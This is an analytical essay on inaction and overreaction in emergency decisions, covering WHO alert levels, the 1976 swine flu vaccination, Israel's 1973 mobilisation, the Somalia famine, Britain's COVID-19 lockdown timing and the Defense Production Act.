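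Ken Rapuano, a White House adviser, said that confirmation would have changed nothing because rescue work was already under way. The House committee disagreed, since a flooded city needs complete evacuation. The federal government first decided to obtain buses on Tuesday, when an official at the Superdome stadium, where thousands of people had taken shelter, saw the water approaching. Most of the buses arrived on Thursday. Ordering them on Monday evening because of one eyewitness report might have wasted some money on idle drivers, but failing to order them when the report was true was far more harmful.

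Invoking the annex might have changed less than its supporters expect. Louisiana's deputy director of emergency preparedness thought it would have brought federal troops several days sooner. But nobody had properly rehearsed the annex, and most federal staff had little experience of sending help without a request. They worried about diverting resources from other places and wasting millions of dollars on duplicate deliveries. A clear order would have removed their doubts about whether they were allowed to act, but they would still have had to improvise the deliveries.

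### The World Health Organization's vote on COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced both problems at once in January 2020. Its highest alarm at the time was the *public health emergency of international concern* (PHEIC). The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, define this as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether to declare one after considering information from the affected countries, the scientific evidence and the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts.

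None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. The Regulations do not specify how unusual an event must be to count as extraordinary, or how large a risk to other states is enough. The disease must pose a risk of spreading between countries, but it need not already be causing outbreaks in several of them.

The committee was divided when it met on 22 January 2020. The Director-General asked it to meet again the next day, after China had announced new containment measures in Wuhan. WHO (2020) recorded 557 confirmed cases in China, 17 of them fatal, and exported cases in other Asian countries. The virus had passed through four generations of infection in Wuhan and two elsewhere in China. By a preliminary estimate, each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, and a quarter of confirmed cases were severe. The committee still did not know the source of the virus or how widely it was spreading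 between people. It remained divided, and the Director-General did not declare an emergency.

Uncertain evidence partly explains the division. Containment might have been fairly easy if each patient infected 1.4 others, the lower estimate, but would have been much harder at 2.5. Several members, however, thought a declaration premature because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the alarm. That objection has little bearing on whether the outbreak met the definition. Travellers had already carried the virus abroad, and an international response was at least potentially necessary. These members seem to have been weighing the consequences of a declaration, and to have wanted a milder option that the Regulations did not offer.

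A week later the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January. China had reported 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly 14 times as many as at the previous meeting, though wider testing may account for some of the increase. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020), 18 other countries had a total of 83 cases. Seven of those patients had not travelled to China, and the virus had spread between people in three of those countries.

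The new evidence settled the matter, but the definition required only a risk of international spread, which had already existed on 23 January. By 30 January, international spread was under way. The committee seems to have applied a stricter threshold than the one in the text, so a criterion meant to anticipate spread worked more like one that confirms it afterwards.

Declaring an emergency had few formal consequences. A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding, and on 30 January the committee advised against any restrictions on travel or trade. Its members still felt the need to say that countries should see the declaration as a sign of support and appreciation for China. They evidently expected many people to take it as a judgement on the country or a reason to shut it out. A committee can easily sense the risk of such reactions, but it is hard to put into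 a formula.

How much the lost week mattered is uncertain. The US government declared its own emergency the day after WHO did, so an earlier WHO declaration might have led it to act sooner. But it then took more than three weeks to ask Congress for money, and there is little reason to think it would have hurried if WHO had made its declaration on 23 January.

### A level above the alarm

On 23 January the committee itself asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert that would better reflect the severity of an outbreak and the measures required. It repeated the request a week later, adding that WHO should find a way to do this without renegotiating the Regulations. The cost-loss rule supports an intermediate level because sharing samples, preparing tests and restricting gatherings have very different costs and so should begin at different probabilities. A yes-or-no alarm starts all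 of them at the same probability.

When governments renegotiated the Regulations, they rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still need advice from WHO. The amendments they adopted in June 2024 instead added a level above the PHEIC, the *pandemic emergency*. Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, explain the new level as an answer to concerns that WHO had no authority to declare a pandemic. That gap was real, but the committee in January 2020 had been troubled by the lack of a level below the PHEIC.

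To count as a pandemic emergency, an event must first be a PHEIC with a communicable disease as its cause. It must then meet four further conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
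- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The phrase "high risk" is useful because it allows the Director-General to act before hospitals are full, but the Regulations do not define it. One expert may take it to mean a one-in-ten chance and another a one-in-two chance, so they could agree on every forecast and still reach different conclusions. The last condition is partly circular, since the declaration is supposed to help governments decide whether they need such action.

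The consequences of the higher alarm are also unclear. WHO's new duty to help countries obtain medicines, vaccines and equipment applies to both levels. In 2025, Habibi and colleagues thought that a pandemic emergency might have substantial legal consequences under a separate pandemic agreement, for instance for sharing pathogen samples and the benefits of research on them, but they considered this largely uncertain.

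The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in the eleven countries that rejected them, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada. Seven of the eleven rejected them because their parliaments must first approve new international obligations, and they intend to withdraw their rejections after that approval. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy appear to have had political objections. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, these countries will not have accepted the legal basis for the declaration.

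The Director-General had to consider the new level in May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced a PHEIC on 17 May but found the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The Congolese province of Ituri had only eight confirmed cases, alongside 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two more patients with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital.

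WHO acknowledged significant uncertainty about the true number of infections and treated it as a reason for concern. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than the confirmed cases showed. WHO's statement at first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, but WHO corrected the statement the same day after a second test came back negative. The decision did not depend on that case.

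The Director-General also made the determination two days before the Emergency Committee met. The committee then agreed on both points, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The new rules probably explain little of the contrast with January 2020, because the definition of a PHEIC still depends on the same two conditions. Ebola was a known and deadly threat, the same region had suffered a large epidemic in 2018–19, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus. In terms of the cost-loss rule, officials started from a higher probability and faced a larger loss. WHO explained how the outbreak met each condition for a PHEIC but gave no comparable reasons for ruling out a pandemic emergency, so the decision offers little guidance on what "high risk" means.

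Some critics think even the lower alarm comes too late. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group that reviews how the world handles outbreaks, examined mpox, a viral disease for which WHO declared emergencies in 2022 and 2024. Els Torreele, who wrote the panel's report, said that by 2023 cases were rising and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact, yet hardly anyone responded until August 2024. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, arguing that once WHO declares an emergency, "we're already acting too late for so many people". An intermediate alert in 2023 might have drawn attention sooner, but it could not have guaranteed supplies. After the 2022 declaration, wealthy countries gave their residents mpox vaccines, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at the centre of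 the epidemic, had none.

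## The political cost of acting first

The usual explanation of inaction bias is that officials who respond early to a threat may suffer for it personally, though each step in the explanation is open to question. Early action causes disruption that everyone can see, such as closed shops or an evacuated town. If the action works, the disaster does not happen, and nobody can see how bad it would have been. Voters and superiors judge officials by what they can see, so an official who wants to keep the job will wait longer than the public interest requires.

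### The official's threshold

The cost-loss rule shows how large the effect could be. With a cost of 1 and an averted loss of 20, society should act once the probability of a real threat passes 5%. Suppose the official takes the blame for the whole cost but gets credit for only a tenth of the averted loss. The averted loss then counts as only 2 to the official, and the threshold rises to 50%. At a probability of 14%, acting has an expected gain of 1.8 for the public but an expected loss of about 0.7 for the official, so an official who understands the threat perfectly may still wait.

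More generally, if the official feels a share *a* of the cost and a share *b* of the loss, acting is worthwhile for the official when

p > (a/b) × (C/L).

The share *b* includes both credit for averting a disaster and blame for failing to prevent one. The official waits too long only if *a* is larger than *b*. If the money comes from a large budget that nobody watches closely, while a disaster would end the official's career, *a* might be a tenth and *b* might be one. The threshold then falls to 0.5%, and the official acts far too readily. Political scientists use the term *blame avoidance* for choosing whatever is least likely to bring blame, and it can lead officials either to wait too long or to act too readily.

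### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters undervalue prevention comes from the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the country's 3,141 counties, excluding Alaska. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training. They then measured how spending in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party, comparing each county with itself over time and allowing for national swings.

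Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $15 is an average, so additional projects would probably have prevented less per dollar. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

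It is less clear why voters behave this way, but they seem to have rewarded help they received directly. Relief won votes only when it went to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Grants to local governments won none, even for visible work like clearing debris. The largest prevention projects also won no votes, which suggests that voters did not overlook prevention just because it is hard to see. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term did no better, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is not a good explanation either. Making an early response more visible may therefore not earn an official much gratitude.

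Voters do sometimes support spending on preparation. After Hurricane Katrina, 64% of Californian voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, much of it for levees far from where they lived. Such interest can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra also looked at Project Impact, a FEMA programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters. The change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in those communities than elsewhere, though other differences between the places might explain it. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was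 later credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

Voters may also have good reasons to reward relief, since a disaster lets them see how well a government works and rewarding a competent response is one way to keep competent leaders. It is hard to tell from election results alone whether voters are reasoning this way or being short-sighted, and *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) examines in theory what such data can reveal. Relief spending also does not always prevent election losses. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Katrina, and the president's party still lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the mishandled first days.

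Even when voters worry about a threat, governments may not act. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, argue that a disaster raises public concern about the future but also uses up the money and staff time that prevention needs. They cite a study of 85 countries in which more frequent and severe hazards were generally not associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. In their own example, the four countries hit by an exceptional number of storms in 1990 passed fewer laws to limit climate change over the next decade than twelve of their neighbours. Sixteen countries are too few to prove much, but if the argument is right, giving politicians more credit for prevention would solve only part of the problem.

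All this research concerns spending on prevention, often years before a crisis. It supports the claim that voters undervalue prevention, but it is only indirect evidence about a mayor or minister who has just received a warning.

### Swine flu, 1976

In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came. The scare began at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, where a swine flu virus infected recruits that winter. Thirteen soldiers fell ill, one of whom died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. By 10 March, when the government's vaccine advisers met, searches in the United States and abroad had found no other outbreak.

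Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decision from files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which the next health secretary commissioned. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. David Sencer, the CDC director, had already discussed stockpiling with his staff and rejected it. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, and they feared that air travellers would spread the virus across the country before a stockpile could be used.

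Fear of blame pushed these officials towards action. One of Sencer's colleagues warned him how a stockpile would look if people died: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". Sencer argued in a memo to his superiors that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". David Mathews, the health secretary, thought no government could tell voters after a pandemic that it had considered a 2% or 5% risk too small to spend money on. He wrote to the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year, although no expert had told him this was certain. President Gerald Ford's advisers told him he could not win politically whatever happened, but one of them thought Sencer's memo was "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford refused. Ford approved the programme in March.

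Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians received the vaccine in about ten weeks, twice the previous record for a flu season. Early on, three elderly people died after visiting the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but nine states temporarily suspended their programmes. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 532 recently vaccinated patients and estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies that the vaccine caused up to about 400 cases. More than 30 patients died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some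 Lessons*, though an early official estimate of one death per two million vaccinations implies about 20.

Sencer lost his post in February 1977. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, wanted his own director after Sencer's ten years in charge, and Califano's team also thought swine flu had made Sencer less effective. The news broke during a public meeting about the vaccine, so the dismissal looked like a punishment. A leading epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer "was canned for doing his job".

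Making the vaccine was easy to justify, even though the programme has become a standard warning against acting too early. Even a 2% chance of a pandemic that kills 50,000 people means 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole programme's budget was about $137 million. Injecting tens of millions of people in October, when no second outbreak had appeared anywhere, required a much higher probability of a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise officials for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to use it, and for not settling what evidence would make them reconsider. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and his former colleague Millar still maintain that overreaction is the better error when lives are at stake, but concede that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate.

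The government was still willing to act after the false alarm. On 29 January 1977, shortly before Sencer lost his job, a different strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only vaccine against it was mixed with the swine flu vaccine. Califano called a public meeting of experts and released the mixture for people at high risk the next day.

### Israel's alert of spring 1973

Israel's surprise in the Yom Kippur War of October 1973 is a common example of how one false alarm can discourage the next response. That spring, after reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, began a costly alert known as Blue-White. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, disagreed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*, he told Prime Minister Golda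 Meir and other ministers on 24 April that Egypt was unlikely to open fire in May. Egypt did not attack that month.

In the autumn Zeira again thought war unlikely, although Egyptian forces were massing at the Suez Canal for what Cairo called an exercise. Elazar's deputy, Israel Tal, urged him to call up the reserves. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Tal argued that a needless call-up would waste money and spoil the holidays, but failing to mobilise before a real attack would be a disaster. His reasoning was close to the cost-loss rule. On 5 October Elazar put only the regular army on high alert. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019) says Elazar managed the risk sensibly up to a point, but that he and Dayan misjudged how well regular troops could hold out without reserves. A firm warning arrived at four the next morning, and the call-up began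 about five hours later. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, the first reservists were just reaching their bases when the fighting started.

The usual explanation is that Israel's leaders did not want to pay for another wasted mobilisation. A Times of Israel article, which appears on QOSHE as *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), gives a somewhat different one. Insiders praised Zeira for staying calm in May, and afterwards neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge him. If so, the false alarm lowered their estimate of the probability of war without necessarily changing how they saw the cost of mobilising. Israel's leaders also had reasons to hesitate that were unconnected with May. *Interlude Complacent Alert* mentions a fear that full mobilisation would escalate the crisis and a belief that the Arab armies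 were only exercising. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* recounts that on the morning of the war Meir was worried that the world would accuse Israel of starting it. Nobody can say how much each reason contributed.

Historians disagree about whether the May alarm was false. According to the Times of Israel article, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt did intend to attack in May, but Syria asked him to wait until it had received new Soviet weapons. Others have credited Israel's preparations with deterring an attack, which would mean the alert had worked even though it looked like a mistake. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes both that Egypt and Syria were about to attack that spring and that Israel deterred them. In October, Israeli leaders could not know which account was true, only that the alert had been expensive and that no war had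 followed.

Dayan, Elazar and Zeira all kept their posts after the alert in May. After they failed to foresee the October attack, with about 3,000 Israeli soldiers dead, they and Meir were "all discredited and soon replaced", according to Project Syndicate's *Did Hezbollah Win?*. Leaders who cared only about their own positions would therefore have had good reason to mobilise if they had thought an attack at all likely. Mistaken confidence seems to explain more of the delay than fear of a second false alarm.

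### Governments that do too much

Research on surprise attacks has mostly concerned leaders who did too little, but over-reaction also does harm. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities followed guidance to avoid ash clouds, however thin the ash. Daily flights fell by more than 80% within three days, which disrupted travel for about ten million people and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. After five days the authorities began to allow flights through thinner ash. They had more to lose by allowing flights than by stopping them, because they would have been blamed for a crash, while airlines and passengers bore the losses from cancelled flights.

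Leaders can also gain from declaring an emergency that the public does not need. In June 1975, after a court annulled her election to parliament, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi had a national emergency declared. Her government jailed opponents without trial, censored newspapers and postponed elections. Rules that make emergency powers hard to activate exist partly to prevent such abuse, so loosening them increases that risk even if most officials are too cautious.

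Voters do not always punish early action. New Zealand went into a strict lockdown in March 2020, before anyone there was known to have died of COVID-19. That October, Jacinda Ardern's Labour Party won about half the vote and a majority of seats, the first majority for any party since the country adopted proportional representation in the 1990s. New Zealanders could see what they had avoided by looking at Italy or Britain, a comparison that is rarely available after a flood. Early action may not fully explain Labour's win. People often rally behind any leader at the start of a crisis, which is why Boris Johnson's approval ratings also rose sharply in spring 2020, even though Britain had locked down late.

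### Telling caution from self-protection

Reluctance is sound when the probability of the threat is lower than C/L, where C is the cost to the public of acting and L is the loss to the public that acting would prevent. C should include the loss of trust from a false alarm, since people may ignore the next warning, but not the damage to the official's career. Outsiders can rarely observe how an official weighs these things, but the official's conduct gives some clues.

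A cautious official who has the public in mind will usually take the steps that risk little and hold back those that risk more. In 1976, for example, Alexander accepted making the vaccine and questioned only when to use it. The US government did much worse in February 2020, when it postponed even the low-risk step of asking commercial laboratories to expand testing. It is also a good sign when officials write down what evidence would change their minds and then act when it arrives. Those who keep asking for more evidence without saying what would be enough are probably protecting themselves.

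Acting on a severe threat is justified even when its probability is low, so most justified responses will turn out to be unnecessary. An agency that has handled such threats for decades with almost no false alarms is therefore probably waiting too long to act, unless its forecasts are exceptionally good.

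## Crises that build gradually

A flood or a surprise attack begins on a particular day, so an inquiry can ask what officials did that day. Other threats grow for months or years before most people call them crises. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call these *creeping crises*. They define a creeping crisis as one that threatens widely shared values or the systems that keep people alive. It develops over time and across places, smaller incidents foreshadow it, attention to it varies, and the authorities deal with it only partly or too weakly. One of their examples is AIDS, which had been killing Americans for years before the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown crisis, after the film star Rock Hudson died in 1985.

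A sudden crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis, has a clear start and finish. A chronic problem, such as poverty or congested roads, can last as long as a creeping crisis, but people already know it well. Boin and colleagues reserve the term "creeping crisis" for newer threats whose course is uncertain and which could disrupt a whole society. The boundary is blurred in practice, since they count antibiotic resistance as a creeping crisis even though doctors have known for decades that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria.

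This definition of a creeping crisis makes delay harder to study. It requires a weak response, so it excludes gradual threats that officials stopped early, and researchers cannot use it to measure how often officials fail. It also groups threats that nobody has noticed with threats that everyone can see, although the two need different remedies.

### Why triggers miss gradual change

Suppose a hospital investigates whenever resistant infections rise by 50% from one month to the next. If they rise by 5% a month, the hospital never investigates, although the number more than triples in two years. The rule compares each month only with the previous one, when infections were already rising. If the hospital instead investigated once infections had doubled since the first month, it would do so after 15 months.

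A fixed threshold can still fail to prompt action, because the day the indicator reaches it looks much like the day before. No visible event justifies closing schools that were open yesterday, and waiting one more day seems to do little harm. Officials also have time to reconsider the threshold as the indicator approaches it, which the US health department did with its pandemic triggers in February 2020. Regulators face the same difficulty with slow credit booms and continuing harms from AI.

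An incident may prompt officials to treat a symptom of a gradual crisis. Boin and colleagues point out that success with the symptom can make people lose interest while the underlying threat keeps growing. They add that politicians may avoid the subject because raising it suggests that they neglected it before. This reason to wait grows stronger the longer they have waited.

Gradual onset does at least give officials time. How much depends on how fast the threat grows.

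### The arithmetic of delay

If a threat doubles every T days, a delay of d days multiplies it by

2^(d/T).

If cases double every 3.5 days, waiting a week means four times as many cases, and waiting one day means about 22% more.

| Doubling time | 3 days' delay | 1 week's delay | 2 weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 1.8 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 7 days | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
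| 35 days | 1.06 times | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |

Exponential growth is easy to underestimate because the early numbers are small. The epidemiologist Jeffrey Shaman, quoted in Planetizen, gives the example of a lily that doubles in size every day and covers a pond on day 30. The lily covers about 3% of the pond on day 25 and half of it on day 29.

Official counts make the problem worse because they lag behind the epidemic. Suppose that patients enter the count nine days after they become infectious and that the epidemic doubles every 3.5 days. Officials then see an epidemic about a sixth of its present size. Deaths might come 16 days after patients become infectious, and if officials wait for them, the epidemic will already have grown about 24-fold in that time.

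Against this stands the value of better information. The doubling time can be added to the earlier example, in which a threat had a 14% chance of being real, a response cost 1 and a week's wait would settle the question. If D is the extra loss that the delay causes when the threat is real, waiting is better when

p × D < (1 − p) × C.

The doubling time determines D. Suppose a real threat would cause a loss of 24 without any response, and a response today would avert 20, leaving 4. If the remaining loss grows with the threat and doubles every 3.5 days, the same response a week later leaves 16, so D is 12. The expected loss from waiting (about 1.7) is then roughly twice the expected saving (about 0.9), and officials should act today. If the remaining loss doubles every 35 days, D is only 0.6 and they should wait. Acting today and waiting are equally good at a doubling time of just over five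 days.

Waiting makes the most sense when the threat is slow or unlikely and the response is expensive. It also has to produce the information needed to decide whether to respond. Waiting a week is worth much less if it settles only half of that question.

### Somalia, 2010–2011

In southern Somalia, famine followed almost a year of warnings. In August 2010, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, forecast poor rains. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) quotes FEWS NET's warning that herding families in areas with little aid were likely to become "extremely food insecure". In March 2011, the network and a United Nations food-security unit warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). The United Nations declared a famine in July.

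The declaration rested on a scale called the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, whose highest phase is famine. An area reaches that phase when:

- at least 20% of households face extreme food shortages;
- more than 30% of people, in practice usually young children, are acutely malnourished;
- more than two people in every 10,000 die each day.

FEWS NET recorded that surveys in 2011 found malnutrition above the threshold in 11 of 16 places and death rates above the threshold in five areas.

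All three famine measures are lagging indicators, and the death rate lags most. In a population of one million, the death-rate threshold is 200 a day, or about 6,000 a month. These thresholds are useful for establishing that a famine exists, and they make it hard to exaggerate one. But they are a poor trigger for sending food, because by the time they are met, many people have died and others are too weak to recover easily.

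Donors nevertheless treated the declaration much like a trigger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why doesn't predicting African famines prevent them?* reports that the aid system mobilised only after July. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, argues that earlier aid could have protected people's livelihoods and kept them from destitution. Delay can do harm even when a food crisis builds slowly, because a family that receives help while its animals are alive may keep its income, but once they have died it needs others to feed it.

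The famine in Somalia probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them under five, according to IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). Better triggers would not have saved them all, because the country was at war and aid workers could hardly reach the farming and herding areas of the south where hunger was worst. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* describes the response as both delayed and politically constrained.

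In February 2017, during the next major drought, the United Nations warned that famine threatened Somalia again, and this time the response came earlier. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* estimates 44,700 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, with a range from 19,400 to 163,800 depending on how many people would have died anyway. Even the highest figure is well below the earlier toll. The two droughts differed in other ways, so earlier aid may explain only part of the difference. Aid agencies have since arranged for some money to be released based on forecasts, without waiting for death counts.

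### Britain, March 2020

COVID-19 spread much faster than a famine develops, but it also began with small numbers. England recorded its first death on 5 March 2020. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that rate, infections multiply by 3.2 to 3.7 in a week.

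*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) reports that the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all failed to see how large and urgent the threat was, and that their response was "too little, too late". A mandatory lockdown was unavoidable by the time they first considered one, and the inquiry found that they should have imposed it a week earlier. In *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". She thought that earlier, lighter restrictions would at least have given ministers time to see whether they worked, and might conceivably have made a lockdown unnecessary. The strongest argument for acting before the evidence is complete is that an early, limited measure also produces information.

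Scientists contributed to the delay. On 11 February, Ferguson's group published its first estimate of how many infected people would die, but the government's modelling committee waited for comparable figures from other groups and reported an estimate only after 1 March. If infections were already doubling as fast as in mid-March, they grew more than twentyfold in the meantime. Checking such an important figure was sensible, but the committee could have passed on the first estimate, labelled as provisional.

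Containment of the virus had failed by 12 March, though the experts did not know how widely it was spreading. In *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, the BBC's Pym reports that the inquiry found the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

None of the four governments had planned for a mandatory lockdown, so Britain's delay was partly a failure to prepare rather than to use a plan. Uncertainty also explains only part of the delay. By the autumn, scientists understood the virus better and testing had improved, yet Hallett found that governments again acted too late. England tried weaker measures in September and October before a second lockdown began on 5 November. Scotland used strict local measures quickly, and its cases grew more gradually.

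### Estimating the lives lost to delay

The inquiry's best-known figure is that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. It comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), in which Knock, Whittles and colleagues fitted a model to English data on deaths, hospital patients and tests, and reran it with different lockdown dates. Starting a week earlier reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. Starting a week later raised them to 132,800. In the same model, extending the lockdown by two weeks at the end would have prevented only about 8,300 deaths by December, far fewer than starting it a week earlier.

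The summary of the inquiry's report said modelling had "established" the reduction. In February 2026 Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this overstated the certainty. It also confirmed with Ferguson that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure of 23,000 therefore assumes voluntary measures on 9 March and a lockdown on 16 March. That lockdown alone, without the earlier voluntary measures, would probably have saved fewer people. The inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

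A more basic criticism is that the model may be wrong about what made infections fall, because it let the trend in transmission change only on selected dates, mostly those of government measures or announcements. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the model so that the trend could change at any time. In their version, infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown began. They conclude that the original model gives no sound basis for estimating deaths under a different timetable, though they do not claim that lockdowns had no effect.

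If Wood and Wit are right, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution did more than the lockdown to curb the epidemic. That weakens the case for an earlier lockdown but leaves much of the case for earlier action. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates that Spain, which had 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic, would have had 3,487 if it had closed down two weeks earlier, and 11,430 if voluntary changes alone had started equally early.

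The best-known American estimate comes from Shaman and his Columbia University colleagues Sen Pei and Sasikiran Kandula. They fitted a model to cases, deaths and travel in US counties, then shifted the whole fall in transmission that began around 15 March to earlier dates. They estimated that a shift of one week would have prevented about 35,000 deaths by 3 May, or 54% of the reported total, and a shift of two weeks about 58,000, or 89%. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* objects that the model combines all the control measures, so it cannot show which ones mattered, and that the results apply mainly to large cities.

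All these estimates assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer knew anyone who was ill. The Columbia researchers acknowledge that compliance might have been weaker. The estimates also cover no more than the first wave, and Knock and colleagues note that an early lockdown could lead to a larger second wave unless autumn measures also came sooner.

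Studies that compare real places support early stay-at-home orders less than the models do. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Policy Responses on Excess Mortality* (Agrawal, Cantor and colleagues, 2021) examined 43 countries and every US state and did not find fewer excess deaths where governments had ordered people to stay home earlier. This result makes the models' precise totals harder to trust, but it does not show that timing was unimportant, because governments often issue such orders when an outbreak is already severe, and people may stay home before any order.

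A count of deaths from the virus leaves out the harm done by the response. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that British presentations of the evidence tended to overstate the risk from COVID-19 and understate the risks of the measures against it. But starting those measures earlier would not necessarily have done more harm. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that acting a week earlier could have cut England's full lockdown from 69 days to 35 and prevented about 34,000 deaths.

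## The Defense Production Act in COVID-19 and for AI

When American hospitals ran short of masks in March 2020, the president could already use the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers fill government orders first. President Trump signed an order on 18 March that prepared the Act for use, but spent the next nine days explaining why he preferred not to compel companies. The first company he compelled was already preparing to build ventilators. Six years later, his administration gave an AI company three days to accept its terms or face action under the Act. Presidents have used the Act freely for some purposes and hardly at all for others, so its history can help show whether officials are reluctant to use it in general or only for certain purposes.

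### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War effort. It has since widened the Act's definition of national defence to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the government can also use the Act to respond to a hurricane or an epidemic. Three of the Act's original seven parts, called titles, remain in force.

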